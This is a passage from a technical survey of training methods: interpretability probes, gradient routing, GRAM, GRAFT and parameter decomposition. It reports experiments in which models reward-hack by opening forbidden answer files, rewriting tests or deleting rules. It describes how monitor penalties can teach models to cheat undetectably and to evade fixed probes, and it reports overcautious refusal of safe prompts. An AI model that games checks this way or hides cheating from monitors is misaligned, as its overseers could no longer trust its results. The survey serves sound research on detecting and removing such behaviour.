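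The system has four probes. The first finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. The third probe scores retractions and the fourth scores corrections, both using the frozen copy's activations. During training, Gemma also rates whether the response is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.

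The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this figure into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

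Most of the improvement requires the probes to keep running after training. Even without reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the researchers connected it to the same probes and inserted its corrections.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not simply become more cautious. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though the score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for rewards from the larger model with web search. That larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

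### Cheating and harmful answers

Fel and colleagues applied expression penalties to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle whose target was in a file the model was told not to open. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates. When they subtracted a probe's cheating score from the reward, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated worked in only one of three runs.

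The effect carried over to chess puzzles that also came with a forbidden solution file, although the model had not trained on chess. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes, the ordinarily trained model in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

Both outcomes fit Nanda's point about acceptable alternatives. The number puzzle had an easy honest solution, because the prompt gave a range for the target and the target was always the lowest number in it. Opening a file is easy to detect without a probe. The experiment shows that an internal score can steer reinforcement learning away from a hack, but it doesn't show that the score would work for a hack that leaves no such trace.

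For harmful answers, the comparison is with a method from outside Goodfire. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to lower a harmfulness probe's score by passing the gradient through the activations. Models quickly learned to evade a fixed probe, but refitting the probe after every update reduced harmful behaviour. The resulting models rarely refused requests. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a chicken fajita recipe for a "bomb dish".

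Fel and colleagues compared this method with a reward from a frozen copy of the model, using a difference between averages as the harmfulness direction. They used Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B from which others had removed the ability to refuse. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, and the safe prompts in the table are ones that the researchers did not use to choose the final models:

| Training | Harm score, Mistral | Safe prompts answered, Mistral | Harm score, Llama | Safe prompts answered, Llama |
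|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 91% | 0.71 | 89% |
| Loss through a refitted probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.19 | 86% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.01 | 81% |

Goodfire's method nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused or failed to answer a third of the safe prompts. Fel and colleagues describe this side effect as "a few more refusals", which understates it for Mistral. Each setting also had only one run. With much longer training, answers to harmful prompts became moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases, and on the set used for model selection, Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. The frozen copy prevents the model from hiding harmful content in its activations, but the model can still learn to write useless text that scores well. The two methods also differ in how well the original probe works afterwards.

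### What the developer has to supply

Every experiment with Mechanistic Shaping depends on a direction that represents the unwanted concept and little else. For sycophancy, Fel and colleagues compared three ways of computing this direction. The best used pairs of replies that contained a short phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", rather than just the letter of the answer. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction could shift the rate at which the model gave in to anywhere between 0% and 90%. The developer also needs a separate test of behaviour to choose the layer, the penalty strength and how often to recompute the direction.

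The developer must also specify the unwanted behaviour more precisely than a word like "sycophancy" does. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a model should stop accepting a user's false premises but should still be polite, and should still agree when the user is right. Similarly, if the women in a set of real résumés have taken more career breaks than the men, the difference between the two averages will include career breaks as well as gender, and the penalty will train the résumé screener to ignore both. Pairs of résumés that differ only in name and pronouns would isolate gender, but the screener could then still mark down career breaks. Before computing the direction, the developer has to decide whether the screener should ignore career breaks too.

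## Can unwanted learning be confined to weights that are later deleted?

Unlike a reliance penalty, gradient routing doesn't need a direction for the unwanted concept, but it does need labelled examples. The developer reserves some weights before training, lets the unwanted examples change only those weights, and deletes those weights after training.

The approach also avoids much of the training pressure that undoes a projection. The reserved weights can learn to predict "matey", which leaves fewer errors to train the rest of the network to predict it.

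### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. They multiply the gradient at chosen neurons by a mask, which can differ from one training example to the next, or even from one token to the next. It takes only a few lines of code:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    act = layer(x)
    x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(act)
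```

The stop-gradient operation returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3. The last line gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3 with a mask of 1 and 0 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3 with a mask of 0, so the neuron contributes to the prediction either way. But the gradient reaches the neuron only through the first term, which is multiplied by the mask. If the mask is 0, the example can't change the weights that feed the neuron.

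To isolate pirate speech, a developer would set the mask to 1 for the reserved neurons and 0 for the others whenever the model trains on pirate text. Values between 0 and 1 slow learning, and negative values reverse it.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the other half. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5–9 but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The test is demanding because a network trained on only one of these sets can normally redraw the other as well. The split relied on a penalty that keeps most of the 32 numbers near zero.

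For language models, the researchers use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on all the data. On selected tokens in the unwanted texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, if necessary to below zero.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

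One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model and a set of computer-written children's stories. The aim was to make the model forget the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, removal by data filtering best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, increasingly so as more data was routed.

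A larger test targeted virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After fine-tuning on web text and retraining on virology, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on virology text. This comparison is uneven because the web fine-tuning ran for 32 steps on ordinary training text, while the virology retraining reused two examples. Stronger evidence that deletion affected more than the 20 routed tokens comes from leaving them out of the calculation, which still gave an increase of 0.17 for virology.

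### Absorption

Gradient routing can cope with missing labels, even though an unlabelled forest story trains all the weights, including those that the developer will keep. Cloud and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call absorption. The labelled stories create useful features in the reserved neurons. These neurons also run on the unlabelled stories and help to predict them, so the other weights have less left to learn.

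A model with two weights shows the effect. Let r be a weight that the developer keeps and f a reserved weight. Both start at zero, and the loss on every pirate text is

½(1 − r − f)²

Labelled texts change only f, while unlabelled texts change both weights equally. If half the texts are labelled and the two kinds are well mixed, f grows on every text and r on only half of them, so f grows twice as fast. Training ends when r + f = 1, with f at 2/3 and r at 1/3. Deleting f then removes two thirds of the pirate speech. If a developer instead filtered out the labelled texts and trained r on the rest, r would reach 1 with enough training, and all the pirate speech would remain.

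If the labelled texts came first, f could reach 1 before r had changed at all, and the unlabelled texts would then leave r unchanged. The reserved neurons may have an even larger advantage in real networks than in this example. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, so a neuron that already affects the prediction strongly also learns faster.

Absorption requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each kind of text its own neurons and switches the others off. In the two-weight example, r alone would then have to fit the unlabelled texts, so it would again reach 1. In the forest experiment, deleting DEMix's forest neurons worked only when every forest story had a label.

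The labels can also be too narrow. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This spread to related words helps a developer who has labelled only the most obvious examples, but it also means that a model could lose its ability to write other sea stories when the weights used for pirate speech are deleted.

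Useful general knowledge can end up in the reserved weights in the same way, and deleting those weights removes it. Later methods therefore switch off the reserved weights for part of training.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed what the mask acts on. Their work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which has two weight matrices:

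neurons = max(0, W₁x)

output = W₂ × neurons

The original method masks the gradient at the neurons. This protects the part of W₁ that feeds the general neurons, but unwanted text can still change all of W₂ because it comes after the mask. The mask also stops the gradient from passing back through the general neurons to earlier layers, which distorts what the reserved neurons in those layers learn.

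Selective Gradient Masking computes the whole gradient as usual. On unwanted text, it then sets the entries for all the general weights to zero before the update. The method treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved |
| Labelled as wanted | General | General |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

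Training on the text labelled as wanted teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. These weights are a small part of the network. In the first experiment, they belonged to 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

That experiment aimed to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues hid the labels of varying shares of the Spanish stories. At every share, their method removed more Spanish and did less damage to English than the original form of gradient routing. It also removed more Spanish than data filtering whenever any labels were missing, but the model's English suffered somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

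The researchers measured how much Spanish still reached the general weights by comparing their model with ordinary models trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, their model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the "leakage" was 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

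These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model give far too low a probability to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if some knowledge survives. The researchers corrected for this elsewhere in the study by adjusting the probability of each token after training, but not when they measured leakage.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They ran Spanish text through a finished model with no masks and measured the gradient for each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish produced much larger gradients than English in the reserved weights, as expected if absorption occurs. In the general weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. They suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, but they did not test this.

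### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment used labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, a topic that made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so an article on medicine could still contain plenty of biology. The comparison included a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

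The results are compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less training compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
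| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because they replaced the missing articles with more text on other subjects. For Selective Gradient Masking, Shilov and colleagues report a general penalty of 5% in some places and 6% in others.

Compared with the strict filter, the new method removed more biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. It compared less favourably with the weak filter. Raising the penalty on biology from 95% to 99% reduced performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment by another 31 points. Shilov and colleagues reply that their method gives a higher biology loss at any given loss on the other subjects. They also argue that large models learn from very few examples, so the few examples a filter misses could matter more in a frontier model than in this experiment. A repeat of the experiment with military history as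 the unwanted subject showed the same pattern.

### GRAM: several topics, each with its own switch

A developer may want to keep the removable weights for some users, such as a biosecurity laboratory with a legitimate need for a model that knows virology. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model was poorly suited to this. Even before deletion, its compute penalty on biology was 85%, because the few reserved weights had to learn almost all of the biology. When the researchers reserved more neurons and masked fewer weights, the penalty fell to 30% before deletion and was still 88% afterwards.

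GRAM, which stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, develops this idea for several topics at once. The company AE Studio built it with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe it. They add a small group of neurons, called a module, to every MLP for each sensitive topic:

output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + …

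Each m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the large core is always on.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Every batch of this text updates the virology module, but the general weights (the core MLPs and everything else outside the modules) are frozen on randomly chosen batches, 70% of them in the smallest experiment and 50% in the larger ones. Letting the general weights learn from some virology text improves the full model, but freezing them more often means that deleting the module removes virology knowledge more cleanly.

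Training on general text always updates the general weights. In some batches, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the model learns to work with or without it. If a module is active in every batch, the model comes to depend on the modules and does much worse on general text once they are removed.

### Measuring removal by compute

Roland and colleagues score their models with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each topic as training proceeds. Then

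compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach this loss) ÷ (all the steps in its training)

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached the GRAM model's virology loss after 6,000, the compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be about 1 for topics the developer keeps and as low as possible for the others. It won't be zero, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English.

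The smallest test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models, one for each of the four topics and one without any of them. They also took a model trained only on the general stories and trained LoRA adapters on top of it.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
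|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on all three measures with a single training run. DEMix did badly even on the topics it was supposed to keep. It has no shared core, so each group of neurons had to learn English from its own small share of the stories.

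The effect is easy to see in the model's writing. One prompt describes a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model writes that Samuel finds a small glowing alien when the "alien encounters" module is on, and that he sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The two stories are about equally coherent.

Adding more topics weakened the separation only slightly. With four to twenty topics, the ratio for removed topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74, while kept topics stayed near 0.9. Roland and colleagues held the total amount of topic text constant, so each module had less text to learn from as the number of topics grew.

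### Dual-use knowledge and larger models

The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens in each of four specialist fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so a difference in scores would reflect the subject rather than the format.

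GRAM again came close to filtering, both on what it kept and on what it removed, and it needed one training run while filtering needed five. LoRA adapters did equally well. Removal by either method withstood a small amount of malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology as the only specialist field. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at each size, and for all three methods the compute ratio on the removed fields fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that a small model's progress on virology is mostly progress in English, which it can get from any text. A larger model learns more that is specific to the field, so it loses more when it misses the field's papers. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and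 Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the removed fields.

The evidence is least certain for the largest models, because each method was run only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM also did better on virology at 5 billion than expected from the trend. In the smaller runs, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules, and the researchers compensated by showing the model specialist text three or four times as often. At 5 billion they fixed the leak but kept the extra specialist text.

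### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

LoRA adapters are simpler than GRAM and did just as well in the main test, but Roland and colleagues found two advantages of GRAM that could justify its added complexity.

GRAM's modules combine better than LoRA adapters. With all four modules on, the 800-million-parameter model did as well at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four active. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every field. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need a separate model trained on filtered data. GRAM's advantage probably comes from its training procedure and not the structure of its modules. In smaller models, GRAM gave similar results whether its modules were groups of neurons or LoRA adapters, although that test did not cover combinations.

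The other advantage appears when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. They treated the unlabelled half as general text when training the filtered and LoRA models, but trained GRAM on it with every module active so that the right module could absorb it.

| Method | General text | Removed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
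| LoRA adapters | not given | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

This is a large difference, and it agrees with the earlier results on forest stories and Spanish. But to get good results, the researchers had to shrink the modules from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%. They tested only the model with every module deleted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the modules were still useful when switched on. They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology in an unusual format. A module trained without any labelled examples of that kind may not absorb it.

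### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable monitor

The same idea can also apply to behaviour. Suppose a monitor detects some of a model's cheating during reinforcement learning. Subtracting a penalty from the reward each time this happens can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent that could reach either a diamond or a ghost on a five-by-five grid. In episodes where someone could check which one it had reached, the reward depended on the result. In all other episodes, the reward was the same for both. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid ghosts when a check was possible and to seek out nearby ghosts when it wasn't. The researchers routed the checked episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules and steered the agent with the diamond module. With checks on 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as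 other methods with checks on 30%.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extended the method to language models. Their version, GRAFT, adds two adapters of equal size to a frozen model. One is for behaviour to retain and the other for behaviour to forget. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. Each adapter's update is then a sum of gradients from different attempts:

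retain adapter: unflagged attempts + 0 × flagged attempts + anchor attempts

forget adapter: unflagged attempts + 2 × flagged attempts

The model makes the anchor attempts on a separate task where it cannot cheat, with only the retain adapter active. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Doubling the gradient for flagged attempts keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. An unflagged attempt changes both adapters, while a flagged one changes only one. Without the doubling, a flagged attempt would have about half the effect on the model's behaviour, and undetected cheating would grow faster than detected cheating. Adam, the usual optimizer, would cancel the doubling because it rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. GRAFT therefore computes this scale from the gradients before masking.

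### What GRAFT removed

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returned its answer and the code that tests the answer, and it earned the reward if the answer passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number is used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected every case of the first kind of cheating and no cases of the other two.

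With no intervention, the model ended up cheating in most attempts. With a penalty, it never replaced the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts before the weights were deleted. Afterward, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning began. When cheating was impossible, it solved 79% of the puzzles, up from 60%, although elsewhere the paper gives the gain as roughly 16 points. With two adapters but no routing, the cheating rate was still about 22%.

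GRAFT's advantage partly depends on the task. When cheating was possible on only half the prompts, inoculation prompting did as well on both measures.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. In one, the model answers simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" and gets extra reward for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects every such word except "indeed". Penalizing the detected words taught the model to say "indeed" all the time, while GRAFT largely removed the habit of using these words, including "indeed". For the anchor attempts in these tasks, the researchers used the same task with a penalty, so the retain adapter did have some contact with the monitor.

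They then made the monitor miss some of the detectable cases too, catching only 50%, 25% or 10% of them. The GRAFT models cheated less than the penalised ones at every detection rate, and even at 10% they often cheated much less than untreated models. But they were often worse at the actual task.

GRAFT can fail. In an addition task, the monitor caught the word "indeed" and missed three similar words. When it instead caught those three and missed "indeed", the finished model cheated about 60% of the time. In a sorting task, the model learned to copy the list unsorted on every prompt, so the retain adapter had no correct answers to learn from, and a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties fail, so these experiments don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

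Another experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Half the training examples showed an agent cheating on coding tasks, and only 20% of those were labelled. The researchers then told the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model cheated on none of them, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. With normal instructions, most of the methods produced little cheating and the differences were unclear. Each method was trained only once. Ward and colleagues add that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat isn't necessarily better, since it hasn't done what the user asked.

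Absorption may not be the main reason for these results. In the number puzzle, the model already earned full reward by replacing the test, so other tricks could add little and it rarely tried them. This explanation can't apply to the 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from fixed examples. In that model, the forget adapter may have made cheating so predictable that there was little left to learn from the unlabelled examples, as in preventative steering. Ward and colleagues consider their own evidence for absorption weak. They looked for the gradient pattern that Shilov and colleagues had found, but did not see a strong separation between the adapters.

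### What has to be decided in advance

All of these methods require the developer to choose a category before training. This works for a known risk such as virology, but not for a habit nobody would think to label, such as "transitional phrases beginning with So". If the developer discovers the habit after training, no block of weights contains it. *Learn to be Unlearned* partly solves this by sorting the training data into clusters by meaning, without human labels. A small router assigns each cluster to the block of weights it will mainly update. To remove an example later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method to the block that holds it. On two standard tests, this damaged the rest of the model less than ordinary unlearning did, with about the same amount of forgetting. But the clusters follow subject matter, so a manner of speaking that runs through every subject might not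 get its own block.

GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking route whole batches or documents, so, like Gradient Atoms, they can't separate the sums from the accent in pirate arithmetic if the two always occur together. Cloud and colleagues route single tokens, which would let a developer send "matey" to the reserved neurons and "twelve" to the general ones. Routing tokens this way ignores context, which they expect some problems to require. Deciding where to send the "be" in "seven and five be twelve" is one such problem.

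Some unwanted knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon, for example, is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they accept that it may be impossible to remove one ability without harming others that depend on it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Data filtering has this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share it.

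Nobody has tested how a GRAM model is affected by instruction-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say it could strengthen or weaken the separation. If the modules are on during this stage, the general weights may come to rely on them, as they did when a module was active in every batch of general text. If the modules are off, the assistant may be unable to use them when a trusted user switches them on. The GRAM experiments also measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they can help someone with a task in virology. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

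## Can a trained network's weights be split into parts and edited one by one?

With gradient routing, a developer has to reserve weights for a behaviour before training starts. Parameter decomposition is a way to try to find the parts a trained network already has, without labels or a list of unwanted behaviours. If one of those parts produced pirate speech, the developer could weaken, delete or rewrite it, even if nobody had anticipated that behaviour before training.

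Lee Sharkey and colleagues have published three versions of the method since January 2025, first at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and then at Goodfire. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the method's developers.

### Rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, which consists of just two vectors. On input x, it produces

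(v · x) u

so v is the piece's read direction and u its write direction. The more of v there is in the input, the more of u the piece adds to the output. The last term, Δ, is a small remainder. Each piece has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but the pieces make up the original weights instead of adding to them.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how this works. Suppose that sums reach the matrix as the input (1, 1) and pirate speech reaches it as (1, −1), and that the matrix splits like this:

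```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 2  2 ]     [  1 -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]  =  [ 2  2 ]  +  [ -1  1 ]
```

The first piece has read direction (1, 1) and write direction (2, 2). The second has (1, −1) for both. On a sum, the first piece reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 4), while the second reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. On pirate speech, the first piece reads 0 and writes nothing, while the second reads 2 and writes 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2).

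Deleting the second piece leaves a matrix of four 2s. Sums still produce (4, 4), but pirate speech now produces (0, 0). The edit changes all four numbers, so nobody could have found it by looking for a single "pirate weight".

The same matrix also splits into its two columns, each a rank-one piece. With that split, a sum uses both pieces, since (4, 4) is (3, 1) + (1, 3), and so does pirate speech. The first split is better because each input uses only one piece. Whether a split has this property depends on the inputs as well as on the matrix.

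Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, would find the same two pieces in this small case. It usually can't in a real network, because a matrix may contain more pieces than it has rows or columns, and the pieces' directions may overlap.

### What counts as a good split

The newest version of the method is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes it and sets four requirements for the pieces it splits the weights into.

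A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates which pieces an input needs. It takes the original model's activations as input and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. Setting each piece's strength anywhere between g and 1 should hardly change the model's predictions, so a piece with g = 1 must stay fully on, while one with g = 0 can be turned down by any amount or switched off.

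| Requirement | What enforces it in training |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original weights | The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty on its squared entries keeps it small |
| Each token needs few pieces | A penalty on the sum of gᵖ over all pieces |
| Any combination of unneeded pieces can be off | A penalty on changes in the model's predictions, under random strengths and under the most damaging strengths that a search can find |
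| Each piece is simple | The rank-one form, and an extra penalty on pieces that many tokens need |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. As p shrinks, the second penalty approaches a count of the pieces in use.

The extra penalty in the last row deals with pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such pieces, which did one job when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one piece over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

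s × log₂(1 + s)

If eight tokens need the same piece, each with g = 1, the penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. If there are instead two pieces, each needed by four tokens, the total penalty is 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so the penalty favours separating the jobs. The plain count would be eight in both cases.

The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose someone added two more pieces to the two-by-two matrix, both with read direction (1, 1), one with write direction (5, 0) and the other with (−5, 0). On a sum, they contribute (10, 0) and (−10, 0), which cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unneeded under a looser test. But removing only one changes the output from (4, 4) to (14, 4) or (−6, 4), so both count as needed under the strict rule, which makes this split worse than the one without them.

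The rule also excludes splits that only memorise. Such a split could have a separate piece for every training text, chosen to reproduce the model's answer to that text and marked as unneeded for all others. With only that text's piece on, the predictions would be perfect, but studying the pieces would teach us nothing about how the model works. This split fails the rule because turning a few of the other pieces partly on would ruin the predictions.

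Someone who edits a model needs this guarantee too. Deleting a piece about biology should not change the model's answers about history, even if the editor has already deleted other pieces.

### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on toy networks whose correct parts were already known. One of these networks compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions than there are inputs, and the method found one part for each input.

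Each part was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network into a thousand parts took a thousand times its memory. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, then trained the sum of the k highest-scoring parts to reproduce the network's output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why this method could not scale. Besides using a lot of memory, it required the researcher to choose k in advance, and it found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. Its gradient-based scores were often poor estimates of the effect of removing a part. A penalty meant to keep the parts simple also shrank them to about 90% of their correct length.

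A poor choice of k could make the first method produce a wrong but plausible result. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method split the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one for each function. The second version identified the matrix as a single unit that every input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think a bad value of k caused the earlier result.

The second version introduced rank-one pieces, the learned importance scores and random strengths for the unneeded pieces. In the toy network that compresses its inputs, it recovered the correct directions almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3% of the true ones. It also handled a three-layer network that had been too hard for the first version. Results for the deeper toy networks still varied between random starting points. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges that the researchers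 had tested the method only on models where they knew what to look for.

On language models, random strengths were too weak a test because they mostly test the average case. Imagine 100 unneeded pieces, half of which push some output up by 0.1 and half down by 0.1. With all of them on, the pushes cancel. Random strengths between 0 and 1 typically shift the output by about 0.3, but leaving on only the pieces that push up shifts it by 5. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the strengths of the unneeded pieces to do as much damage as possible while the pieces are trained to withstand it.

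An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. Networks seem to contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, as in this example, and Bushnaq and colleagues still want to count those circuits as unneeded. When they evaluate a split, they therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so that it can exploit a systematic flaw but not the accidental noise in one sentence.

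### What VPD found in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They split every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to vectors and back, a total of 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token, or about 2%.

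To check how much of the model these pieces explain, the researchers left out the remainder and switched various pieces off. They compared the resulting loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training after which the original model did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
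| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces that VPD marks as needed predict text about as well as the model did 12% of the way through its training, so they lack much of what it learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the comparable figure for putting a large SAE into a single layer of GPT-4 was 10%, although they warn that such different models are hard to compare. The gap matters less for editing than for explanation, because an editor can change one piece and leave the other pieces and the remainder in place.

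The model fails the strict test when an adversarial search looks for the most damaging deletions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so deleting some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces completely changes the model's output. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on which deletions people will make in practice.

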